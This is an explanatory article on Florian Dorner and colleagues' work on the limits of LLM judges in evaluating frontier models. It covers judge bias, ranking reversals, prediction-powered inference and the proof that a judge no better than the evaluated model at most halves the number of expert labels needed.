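# Florian Dorner on the limits of LLM judges for evaluating frontier models

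## Why a judge that usually agrees with experts can still misrank models

Florian Dorner studies how to evaluate machine-learning models, particularly how far one language model can replace human experts in grading another. In March 2026, Dorner's website listed a position as doctoral fellow at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems. Dorner's advisers are Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich. Dorner holds master's degrees in mathematics from FU Berlin and in science, technology and policy from ETH Zurich. Earlier papers on Dorner's publication list cover fairness in text classification, pricing algorithms that might learn to collude, and forecasts of AI progress. Most of the recent ones concern benchmarks and the quality of their data.

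In the best known of these, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge model no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert labels an evaluation needs. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Social Foundations of Computation News*, 2025). The proof concerns judges whose errors the evaluator has already corrected. The paper first discusses why judges need this correction even though many of them agree with experts most of the time.

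### What an LLM judge replaces

Measuring how good a new model is requires ground-truth labels, which are trusted verdicts on its outputs from an answer key or an expert. Experts are slow and expensive, and as models improve, fewer people can tell whether an answer is right. But using fewer labels makes the measurement less precise. If a model is right 80% of the time, 100 labels pin down its accuracy only to within about 8 points either way, and 1,000 labels to within about 2.5. Leading models often differ by less than that. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also argues that small labelled sets cannot separate a real improvement from noise.

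An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' outputs in place of a human annotator. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) puts its cost orders of magnitude below a human's. The judge's task depends on the test. In question answering, it can answer each question itself, and the evaluator marks the tested model correct wherever the two answers match. In an arena comparison, two models respond to the same prompt and the judge picks the better response, as a human rater would. In a safety test, the prompts are designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the judge decides whether each response is safe.

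All of these end in a yes or a no for each output, so the same arithmetic covers them. (It also covers crowdworkers who stand in for experts.) Call an output good if the ground-truth label would mark it as correct, better or safe, and say that the judge passes an output when the judge score is a yes. Three numbers then describe everything that matters about one judge and one evaluated model:

- b, the true score: the share of the model's outputs that are good
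- p, the true positive rate: the share of the good outputs that the judge passes
- q, the true negative rate: the share of the bad outputs that the judge fails

From these follow the agreement rate, which is how often the judge score equals the ground-truth label, and the judge bias, which is the average judge score minus the true score:

agreement rate = b × p + (1 − b) × q

judge bias = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

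If a model produces 1,000 outputs with b = 0.80, p = 0.90 and q = 0.70, the judge passes 720 of the 800 good outputs and wrongly passes 60 of the 200 bad ones, so the average judge score is 78%. The agreement rate is 86%, because the judge is right about 720 good outputs and 140 bad ones. The bias is only −2 points because the 60 false passes nearly cancel the 80 false fails.

The agreement rate falls with the sum of the two kinds of mistake, while the bias is the difference between them. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and have almost no bias, or make relatively few and have a bias as large as its error rate, if the mistakes all go the same way. Bias can change the ranking only if it differs between models.

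### A judge that turns the ranking upside down

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and the judge answers 80 of them correctly. The judge grades two models that also answer those 80 correctly. In total, the weaker model gets 85 questions right and the stronger one gets 95.

Both models match the judge on the 80 questions it gets right. The judge is wrong on the other 20, and because each question has only two possible answers, a model matches it there only by also being wrong. The weaker model is wrong on 15 of the 20, so it matches the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions. The stronger model is wrong on 5, so it matches on 85. The weaker model therefore gets an average judge score of 95% with a true accuracy of 85%, while the stronger model gets 85% with a true accuracy of 95%.

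This is Proposition 1 of Dorner and colleagues, and it holds for any number of such models. The average judge score equals the judge's accuracy plus one minus the model's true accuracy, so each point of real improvement lowers that score by a point. The judge therefore ranks the models in exactly the reverse order, and a larger test only makes this wrong ranking more certain.

The judge in this example is wrong on 20 questions, and the better a model does on those 20, the lower the judge scores it. This happens without any bias toward long answers or the judge's own style. The example assumes that the stronger models are right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, who observed that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly better item by item. With more than two possible answers the effect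 weakens, since two models can be wrong in different ways.

In 2024 the researchers tested the effect on a real benchmark, MMLU, which measures world knowledge with four options per question. In a semi-synthetic test, they used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key for Claude Sonnet and for fictitious improved versions of it, made by changing wrong answers into correct ones. In a second test, with only real models, they used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which were 79% accurate, to grade the ten models that led the HELM leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking was badly disturbed both times, though with the real models it was not completely reversed. Part of that disturbance arises because Llama-3 70B was itself among the ten, as a plot in Dorner and colleagues' 2025 conference version shows, and a model graded against its own answers gets full marks whatever its true rank.

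### What 85% agreement guarantees

People usually justify using an LLM judge by citing how often it agrees with experts. On MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, the judge models agreed with expert annotators about 85% of the time. Proposition 2 shows that if the agreement rate is r, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, the bias can therefore be as large as 15 percentage points up or down.

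The proof makes all of the judge's errors on a given model go in the same direction. Suppose a model has a true score of 60%, and the judge passes every good output (p = 1) and fails 62.5% of the bad ones. The agreement rate is 85% and the average judge score is 75%. Now suppose a second model has a true score of 88%, and the judge fails every bad output (q = 1) and passes about 83% of the good ones. The agreement rate is again 85%, but the average judge score is 73%. The judge therefore ranks the second model lower, although its true score is 28 points higher. Without further assumptions, only a true gap above 30 points, twice the possible bias, guarantees the correct ranking.

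Leading models' scores commonly differ by a few points. To be sure of correctly ranking two models that are 2 points apart, a judge would need to agree with experts on 99% of each model's answers.

An imperfect judge is most likely to underrate the best models, because they produce few bad outputs that it could pass by mistake. If a model's true score is 95%, only 5% of its outputs are bad, so false passes can add at most 5 points. A judge with an agreement rate of 85% is wrong on 15% of outputs, so false fails must remove at least 10 points. The judge therefore underrates the model by at least 5 points.

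Proposition 2 describes a worst case that an ordinary judge should not be expected to reach. It shows that an agreement rate guarantees little by itself, but not how real judges behave. GPT-4 and Llama-3 are also old models, and newer judges are better in some respects. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the strongest judges changed 12 to 15%. The strongest judges were clearly more consistent, though the test covered only eight judges and one dataset. But preferences for length or position are only one source of judge bias. A judge with neither preference still gives wrong verdicts on questions it cannot answer, and Proposition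 1 requires only such errors.

Letting several judges vote helps less than one might hope. A majority vote removes independent errors, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that judges' errors are correlated. For juries of similar judges, a forecast of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors was typically off by 8 to 9 points, while one that allowed for correlation was off by less than 1.

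In a more recent case, a judge's raw verdicts misranked two real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their true accuracies on the mathematics questions were 0.3 points apart, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction. Near-ties are easy to misrank, but they are also what evaluators of competing models mostly face.

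### A poor judge that ranks well

High agreement is not necessary for a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues built an artificial judge for MMLU that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. By the usual standard this judge is much worse than GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, but it preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly.

A judge that answers only 60% of questions correctly can still rank models in the right order if its errors are unrelated to the models. A model's correct answer matches the judge's with probability 0.60. A wrong answer matches only if the judge picks the same one of the three wrong options, which has probability 0.40 / 3, or about 0.13. These probabilities are the same for every model, so the average judge score is about 0.13 + 0.47 × b, where b is the model's true accuracy, and it rises with b. A model with 85% true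 accuracy scores 53%, and a model with 95% scores 58%. These scores are 32 and 37 points too low, but the order is right. The 10-point gap between the models has shrunk to less than 5, so it takes more questions to detect.

The table below compares this judge with the one from Proposition 1, using the same two true accuracies. The last column shows the balanced agreement, which is the mean of p and q.

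| Judge | True score | p | q | Agreement rate | Average judge score | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, models right wherever it is right | 85% | 0.94 | 0 | 80% | 95% | 0.47 |
| 80% accurate, models right wherever it is right | 95% | 0.84 | 0 | 80% | 85% | 0.42 |
| 60% accurate, random errors | 85% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 64% | 53% | 0.73 |
| 60% accurate, random errors | 95% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 61% | 58% | 0.73 |

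An evaluator who chose by agreement rate would take the judge that reverses the ranking, while one who chose by balanced agreement would take the other. Balanced agreement gives good and bad outputs equal weight, however rare either may be. When 95% of a model's outputs are good, the agreement rate depends almost entirely on p, and a judge can reach 95% by passing everything. That judge's balanced agreement is 0.5, the same as for coin flips. In the first two rows of the table, q is zero, so the judge catches none of the two models' errors, but the 80% agreement rate does not show this.

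Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Balanced Accuracy* that if p and q are the same for two models, the judge multiplies the true gap between them by p + q − 1. This factor is known as Youden's J, from medical testing, and equals twice the balanced agreement minus one. For the random-error judge it is 0.47, the factor in the formula above. If it is zero, the judge's scores carry no information about the gap, and if it is negative, they reverse the ranking.

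In their safety example, the choice of measure determines which of two judges ranks higher. Among 1,000 labelled responses, 83 were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a rule that cleared every response would score almost 92%. The first judge has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and would show a true 10-point gap between two models as 6.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the second.

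In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, Collot and colleagues found that balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for raw accuracy. The simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every model. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the standard benchmarks for judges still report raw agreement as their headline figure. For the 21 judge models in that study, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

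Balanced agreement also has a weakness, because p and q can change with the evaluated model. On Fiedler's biology questions, p + q − 1 for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, which is so close to zero that the judge may not have separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones at all. For the other judge in the study, Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.53 and 0.18. A high value on one model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge will do well on another's, and measuring p and q again requires ground-truth labels for the new model's outputs.

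## Correcting the judge with trusted labels and calculating the saving

An evaluator who has to label some of the new model's outputs anyway can use those labels to remove the judge bias. The standard method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It needs n randomly chosen outputs with both a ground-truth label and a judge score, and N other outputs with only a judge score. N is usually much larger than n.

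PPI averages the judge scores on the N outputs and subtracts the bias measured on the n labelled ones:

PPI estimate = average judge score on the N outputs − (average judge score − average label on the n outputs)

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Both groups of outputs come from the same random draw, so their average judge scores have the same expected value and cancel in expectation, leaving the expected label, b. This holds for any p and q, and therefore for every evaluated model. With enough labels, the corrected estimates would rank the models correctly even with the judge that reversed the ranking.

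How many labels are enough depends on the variance of the estimate:

variance = Var(judge score) / N + Var(judge score − label) / n

More judge scores shrink the first term towards zero. The second term shrinks only with more labels.

For a model with b = 0.90 and a judge with p = 0.87 and q = 0.67, the agreement rate is 0.85, the same as on MT-Bench. The average judge score is 0.816, so the judge bias is −0.084. The variance of the difference between judge score and label is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, 0.15 − 0.007 = 0.143. The variance of the label alone is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Even with unlimited judge scores, this form of PPI is therefore noisier than using the labels alone, and 1,000 labels with PPI give the same precision as about 630 without it.

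### Giving the judge less weight

The remedy is a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

weighted estimate = average label on the n outputs + λ × (average judge score on the N outputs − average judge score on the n outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it is the plain average of the labels. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. If the judge passes more of the labelled outputs than of the rest, the labelled sample was probably a little too easy, and the estimate should come down by an amount that depends on λ.

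Suppose that 900 of 1,000 labelled outputs are good, matching the true share of 90%, but the judge by chance passes 804 of them instead of the typical 816. The labels alone would give the correct estimate. Using the judge with λ = 1 raises it to 91.2%, while λ = 0.32 raises it only to 90.4%.

The best weight follows from writing out the variance, where Cov is the covariance of label and judge score:

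variance = [Var(label) − 2λ × Cov + λ² × (1 + n/N) × Var(judge score)] / n

This is a parabola in λ, with its lowest point at

λ* = Cov / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge score)]

In the example, λ* is 0.32 when N is very large. The estimate at λ* never has a higher variance than the estimate from the labels alone, because λ = 0, which uses only the labels, is always an option.

The method is older than LLM judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used it to correct metrics such as ROUGE, which compares a system's text with a reference text. They borrowed the idea from control variates, a standard way to reduce noise in simulations. Costs fell by only 7 to 13%, partly because the metrics correlated poorly with human verdicts (0.31 for one question-answering system) and partly because the human verdicts were noisy. Angelopoulos,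 Bates and colleagues named the method in 2023 in *Prediction-powered inference*, which offered it to scientists with a small experimental dataset and a large set of machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, then added the weight λ. Survey statisticians already had equivalents of both versions under other names.

### The sample efficiency factor

Dorner and colleagues measure the gain with the sample efficiency factor τ, the variance of the labels-only estimate divided by the variance of the corrected one. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so if τ is 1.2, the corrected estimate is as precise as a labels-only estimate with 1.2 times as many labels.

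Putting λ* back into the variance gives

variance at λ* = [Var(label) / n] × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between judge score and label. The labels-only variance is Var(label) / n, so

τ = 1 / [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

For yes/no scores, the squared correlation depends only on b, p and q. If a is the average judge score,

ρ² = b × (1 − b) × (p + q − 1)² / [a × (1 − a)]

In the example this is 0.09 × 0.54² / 0.150, or about 0.175. The table shows what 1,000 labels are then worth.

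| Outputs with a judge score only (N) | τ | 1,000 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,096 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 1,189 |
| 100,000 | 1.21 | 1,209 |
| Unlimited | 1.21 | 1,212 |

Ten judge scores per label bring most of the gain, and going beyond a hundred adds almost nothing. With unlimited judge scores, τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is finite unless the correlation is perfect. In the example, where the judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time, the 95% margin of error falls only from 1.86 points to 1.69.

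Even unlimited judge scores have a finite value because the evaluator learns only one number from them, the share of outputs that the judge passes. That share is 81.6% in the example, but it would be the same for a model with b = 0.80 if the judge had p = 0.95 and q = 0.72 on its outputs. The evaluator needs labels to tell these two cases apart, and has only n of them however large N becomes.

### Why a better formula does not help

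Dorner and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased estimator based on n random pairs of label and judge score plus N further judge scores has a lower variance than PPI at λ*. The theorem does not cover estimators that also use the prompts themselves.

The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits the precision of unbiased estimators. The limit depends on how much the probabilities of the possible data change when the unknowns b, p and q change. The researchers added up the information that the pairs and the single judge scores carry about these unknowns, and inverted the resulting matrix with computer algebra software. The entry that bounds the variance of estimates of b equals the variance of PPI at λ*. Chaganty and colleagues had already proved a related optimality result, but only for the worst case among all distributions with the same variances and correlation.

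In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion for large samples by a different method. They also tested a competing method from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which estimates p and q from the labelled outputs and then solves for b. It divides by p + q − 1, which is close to zero when the judge is weak, so any error is magnified. On human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, the Rogan–Gladen 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, nearly the full range from 0 to 1. Unweighted PPI gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44, and weighted PPI gave 0.27 to 0.30.

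If p and q were known in advance, the share of passes would determine b, and unlimited judge scores could replace the labels entirely (unless p + q = 1). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a step in this direction by building the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. Theorem 5 does not account for reliable outside knowledge of these rates, so such knowledge could in principle allow a larger saving. It is hard to get for a new model, though, because a judge's error rates can change with the evaluated model.

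### Where the factor of two comes from

Theorem 5 shows that the saving from a judge depends on ρ². Theorem 6 bounds ρ² at the evaluation frontier, which Dorner and colleagues describe by the condition that the agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's true score, b. If 0.5 ≤ agreement rate ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5. It follows that τ ≤ 2, however many judge scores there are (Corollary 7). For questions with two possible answers, the agreement rate equals the judge's own accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no better at the questions than the model it grades.

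The proof looks for the judge with the highest ρ² under this condition. Once the agreement rate r and the true score b are fixed, choosing q also fixes p, so ρ² is a function of q alone. Its slope is zero at two values of q. At one of them ρ² is zero, and the other is negative, which no rate can be. The maximum must lie at an end of the range, q = 0 or q = 1. At q = 0, ρ² never exceeds 1/9. At q = 1 it is

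ρ² = (1 − b) × (b + r − 1) / [b × (2 − b − r)]

This grows with r, so it is largest when the agreement rate reaches its limit, r = b. It then equals 1 − 1/(2b), which makes τ equal to 2b. The maximum τ is therefore 1.8 for a model with a true score of 90%, and it approaches 2 only as the true score approaches 100%.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 990 are good and 10 are bad. The judge fails all 10 bad outputs and wrongly fails 10 good ones, which is the fewest mistakes the condition allows. The 980 outputs that pass are all good, so all the remaining uncertainty is in the 20 that fail, each of which is equally likely to be good or bad. This leaves a variance per output of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, compared with 0.0099 before, so the judge has removed almost exactly half of the variance.

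The judge in the running example falls well short of this. Out of 1,000 outputs, it fails 184, of which 67 are bad, and passes 33 bad ones. The best possible judge with the same b and the same agreement rate has q = 1 and p = 0.83. It fails 250 outputs, including all 100 bad ones, and its τ is 1.5. With this judge, 1,000 labels would be as useful as 1,500 without a judge, compared with 1,210 for the judge in the example, although both judges make 150 mistakes. For a model that is mostly right, a judge that is too strict saves more labels than an equally accurate one that is too lenient.

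The method above estimates the score of a single model. If only the gap between two models matters, choosing both weights together gives a somewhat better estimate, because some of the errors in the two scores cancel. Dorner and colleagues give the formulas, but warn that a model's estimated score then depends on which model it is compared with, so the comparisons may not produce one consistent ranking.

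### Judges that save almost nothing

The factor of two is an upper limit, and a judge with a high agreement rate may not save any trusted labels. In Proposition 8, p = b and q = 1 − b, so the judge passes the same share b of good and bad outputs, and its verdict is unrelated to quality. For a model with a true score of 95%, the agreement rate is still 90.5%. The judge bias is zero, but ρ is also zero and τ is 1.

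This judge saves no labels even though it has no bias, because the evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero. An evaluator who did know could average the judge scores. But the bias varies from model to model, so the evaluator has to measure it for each one, and with this judge that takes as many labels as measuring the true score directly.

Proposition 11 covers the case of the judge that reversed the ranking, in which the evaluated model is right whenever the judge is. In this case τ is at most 1.125, and it gets that high only when the judge is barely better than a coin flip and the model has 75% accuracy. When the judge with 80% accuracy grades a model with 85% or 95% accuracy, τ is about 1.01, so 1,000 labels are as useful as 1,009 would be without the judge. The optimal weight is negative here because the judge passes bad outputs more often than good ones.

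Ranking models well doesn't guarantee a large saving either. For the random-error judge grading a model with 95% true accuracy, τ is only 1.04.

Balanced agreement gives a rough idea of the possible saving. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed the absolute value of p + q − 1. For Mistral Large on Fiedler's biology questions, this bound limits τ to about 1.10 for Gemma's answers and 1.61 for Qwen's.

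### The cost of estimating the weight

These values of τ assume that the evaluator uses λ* exactly. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ* from the same few labels. *PPI++* guarantees that the weighted estimate is never worse than labels alone, but only in the limit of many labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the weighted estimate performs with few labels.

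For normally distributed scores, estimating the weight lowers the variance only if the correlation is stronger than 1/√(n − 2) in either direction. This threshold is still a useful rule of thumb for yes/no scores, which are not normally distributed. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.42, so 8 labels are enough. The judge from Proposition 11 with 80% accuracy would need about 110, and with fewer the evaluator would do better to ignore it. If judge scores are unrelated to the labels, estimating the weight always raises the variance. In the version that Mani and colleagues recommend, the increase is 11% with 20 labels and 2% with 100.

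The usual error bars do not show this loss of precision. When the same labels are used to estimate both the weight and the final result, the standard formula always gives a smaller variance than for labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The remedy is to split the labels into two halves, estimate the weight for each half from the other, and average the two results.

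The loss is small for evaluations with hundreds of labels and a reasonable judge, but it means that the factor of two applies to an ideal case and that real savings are somewhat below the calculated τ.

### Judges that give probabilities

A yes/no verdict discards any information in the judge's uncertainty. An answer that the judge gives a 55% chance of being correct counts the same as one it gives a 99% chance. Theorem 10 extends the limit to scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

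Such a score rarely equals the label, so Dorner and colleagues replace the agreement rate with soft agreement, the average probability that the judge assigns to the true verdict. They calculate it after recalibration, which replaces each score with the actual share of good outputs among the outputs that received it. If soft agreement is no higher than b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, and τ for PPI is again at most 2.

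The proof is shorter than for yes/no scores. Among outputs with a recalibrated score c, a share c is good, so the mean squared error is c(1 − c) and soft agreement falls short of 1 by 2c(1 − c). Over all outputs, the mean squared error is therefore half the shortfall. At the frontier the shortfall is at least 1 − b, the evaluated model's own error rate, so the mean squared error is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance of the label is b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it remains and τ is at most 2b, as before. The same steps work for judges better than the model. If the judge's shortfall is at least ε times the model's error rate, with ε no greater than 1, τ is at most 2/ε, or 4 for a judge with half the model's errors.

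Theorem 10 is weaker than Corollary 7 in that it covers only PPI. With graded scores, three numbers are no longer enough to describe the joint behaviour of judge and labels, and the researchers could not extend the proof of Theorem 5 to all unbiased estimators. PPI is also not always the best method for graded scores, because it adjusts for the judge score along a straight line, while the true share of good outputs may rise with the score along a curve. In simulations with three-level ratings, Chen and colleagues obtained shorter intervals by estimating the average label separately for each rating.

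The efficient estimator of Chen and colleagues probably does not avoid the limit. It amounts to recalibrating the judge scores before correcting them, and the proof of Theorem 10 already allows for the best possible recalibration. Together, these results imply that, with many labels, a factor of two is also the most that estimator can achieve under the same condition on soft agreement.

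## Checking whether the factor-of-two limit applies

The factor-of-two limit applies only if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's true score. In 2024, Dorner and colleagues measured τ on three benchmarks, in cases that meet this condition and in cases that don't. They calculated τ from the correlation between judge scores and labels, assuming unlimited judge scores and the best weight, so each value is an upper limit on how much labeling the judge could have saved.

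### Savings on the models of 2024

For MMLU, the researchers took most models' answers from the HELM leaderboard, ran Llama-3.1 405B themselves, and merged all subjects into a single test. τ exceeded two only when flagship models judged Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. For every other pair, τ stayed below two, often far below, even when GPT-4 (84% accurate) judged Llama-3 70B (79%).

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, no combination of judge and evaluated model reached a factor of two. The strongest judge, Palmyra-X, fell short even when evaluating the weakest model, again Llama-2 7B.

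MT-Bench had six models and one judge, GPT-4. The label was the experts' majority vote on which of two responses was better, and the researchers dropped ties. τ came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem does not explain this result, because its condition fails for a typical model. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average true score is about 50%, well below the 85% agreement usually reported for this benchmark. τ could therefore exceed two in principle, but the judge was not accurate enough. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge's errors are evenly split, 85% agreement gives a τ of 1.96.

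The researchers also tested whether a judge's probabilities save more ground-truth labels than its yes/no verdicts. They took the probabilities that Llama-3.1 405B gave to the four MMLU options and used the one for the evaluated model's answer as the judge score. This raised τ in every case. τ stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

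Earlier applications of PPI to LLM judges had similar results. In those that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

### The same quantity on newer models

These models are all old now, but two papers from 2026 report enough about newer ones to calculate τ. The votes on Claude Opus 4 in the test by Chen and colleagues come from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous responses. In the table, p is how often the judge preferred Claude when the user did, and q is how often the judge preferred the other model when the user did. The last two columns follow from these rates and the true win rates.

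| Claude Opus 4 against | Judge | p | q | ρ² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

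Each row is based on only 41 to 49 labelled votes, so the individual values are very uncertain. The highest τ in the table could be anywhere from about 1 to about 2. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences over the full dataset, with a correlation of only 0.18, which makes τ about 1.03.

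GPT-5.2 agreed with about 73% of the votes between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each model won about half the time. The judge was therefore well above the limit's threshold, so the frontier condition does not explain these low values. A more likely reason is that users disagree with one another about which response is better, and no judge can predict that disagreement, however capable it is. A newer judge may do better where the labels are less noisy, and we can infer little from these results about tests with an answer key.

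With so few labels, the judge can make the estimate worse. By a rule of thumb from Mani and colleagues, a judge with a ρ² of 0.02 lowers the variance only if the evaluator has more than about 50 labels, or more than about 100 if the evaluator splits them to get valid error bars. In their exact formula for the split version, the judge's reduction in variance shrinks as 1/n, while the variance added by estimating the weight shrinks as 1/n², so the added variance matters mostly in small samples. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, the split version needed about 20 labels before it beat using the labels alone. These results are consistent with the factor of two, which is only an upper limit.

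### When the judge is right more often than the model

Dorner and colleagues accept that τ can exceed two if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. τ is 5.1 if the evaluated model's true score is 60%, 3.7 if it is 80%, and 1.8 if it is 95%. τ falls even though the judge's accuracy stays the same, because a better model produces fewer bad outputs, so a larger share of the outputs the judge marks as bad are actually good.

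The same applies if the judge is a stronger model. The limit is then 2/ε, where ε is the ratio of the judge's errors to the model's (Theorem 16). For yes/no scores, this requires both the agreement rate and the true score to be at least 50%. A factor of 10 therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many errors as the model. This is realistic when the model being tested is small and cheap and the judge is the best model available. Dorner and colleagues point out that many applications use weaker models to save money, so evaluating them efficiently is still useful. A developer whose new model is the best available has no such judge unless judging is easier than answering.

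Even a judge weaker than the evaluated model can exceed the limit on open-ended questions. When there are more than two possible answers, the agreement rate can be higher than the judge's accuracy, because the judge correctly marks the model's answer wrong when the two make different mistakes.

Suppose a model correctly answers 400 of 1,000 questions that each have many possible answers, and the judge correctly answers 350 of those 400 and no others. If the two never give the same wrong answer, the judge passes 350 outputs, all of them correct, and fails 650, of which 50 are correct. The agreement rate is 95% and τ is 5.2, although the judge is less accurate than the model. If each question had only two possible answers, τ could not exceed 1.125 for a judge that is right only where the model is right.

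This advantage depends on how often the judge and the model make the same mistake. If they share more than about 95 of the 600 wrong answers, τ falls below two, and if they share 180, it is 1.5. Dorner and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where judging and answering are about equally hard, so their theorem doesn't cover this example. But the example shows that "the judge is no better than the model" is too loose a test on hard, open-ended benchmarks, and that the evaluator has to measure the agreement rate.

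Combining several judges does not reliably produce a stronger one, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, on three language-inference datasets and a preference task. The panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The limit also applies to panels, because a panel's verdict is itself a judge score.

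### Choosing which outputs to label

The theorems assume that the evaluator labels a uniform random sample. An evaluator can instead divide the test into groups, called strata, and correct the judge separately in each. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some subjects, and τ could exceed two in those subjects.

Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1 405B, τ was higher in most subjects than on the whole test, but it was below two in every subject. When the roles were reversed, τ exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama. Each subject has far fewer questions than the full test, so some of these seven cases may be noise. Dividing the test into strata also makes estimates more precise without any judge, and the researchers left that gain out of τ.

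The evaluator can also use the results so far to decide what to label next, for example by comparing closely ranked models more often. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended PPI to this case in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They weight each human vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models, so that frequently compared pairs do not dominate the ranking. They also give the judge a separate weight for each pair.

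Sargent and colleagues' method cut costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. That would be a factor of just over two, but it isn't comparable with τ because part of the saving came from choosing cheaper comparisons. The method doesn't assume uniform sampling, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. They also proved that as long as the judge is imperfect, some random sampling has to continue, or the estimates lose their usual precision.

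An October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard shows why a factor of two may not be enough. The data were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model, and doubling the number of votes would narrow the underlying confidence intervals by only 29%.

### Accepting some bias

Theorem 5 covers only unbiased estimators. A slightly biased one can have a smaller total error if its variance is low enough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses this trade-off in its constrained maximum-likelihood method, which restricts each of the judge's error rates to a 75% credible interval computed from the labelled outputs. This prevents the estimate from taking implausible values when there are few labels.

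The mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with the other methods that do not use strata. With strata based on the judge's confidence, it fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. These reductions are equivalent to having about 1.1 and 1.4 times as many labels, on top of whatever the alternative method already saved. In principle, the total label saving could exceed a factor of two without contradicting the theorem. But the gains were largest with few labels, which makes sense because the method adds no outside knowledge of the judge. The bias may also differ between models, which is a problem for ranking them.

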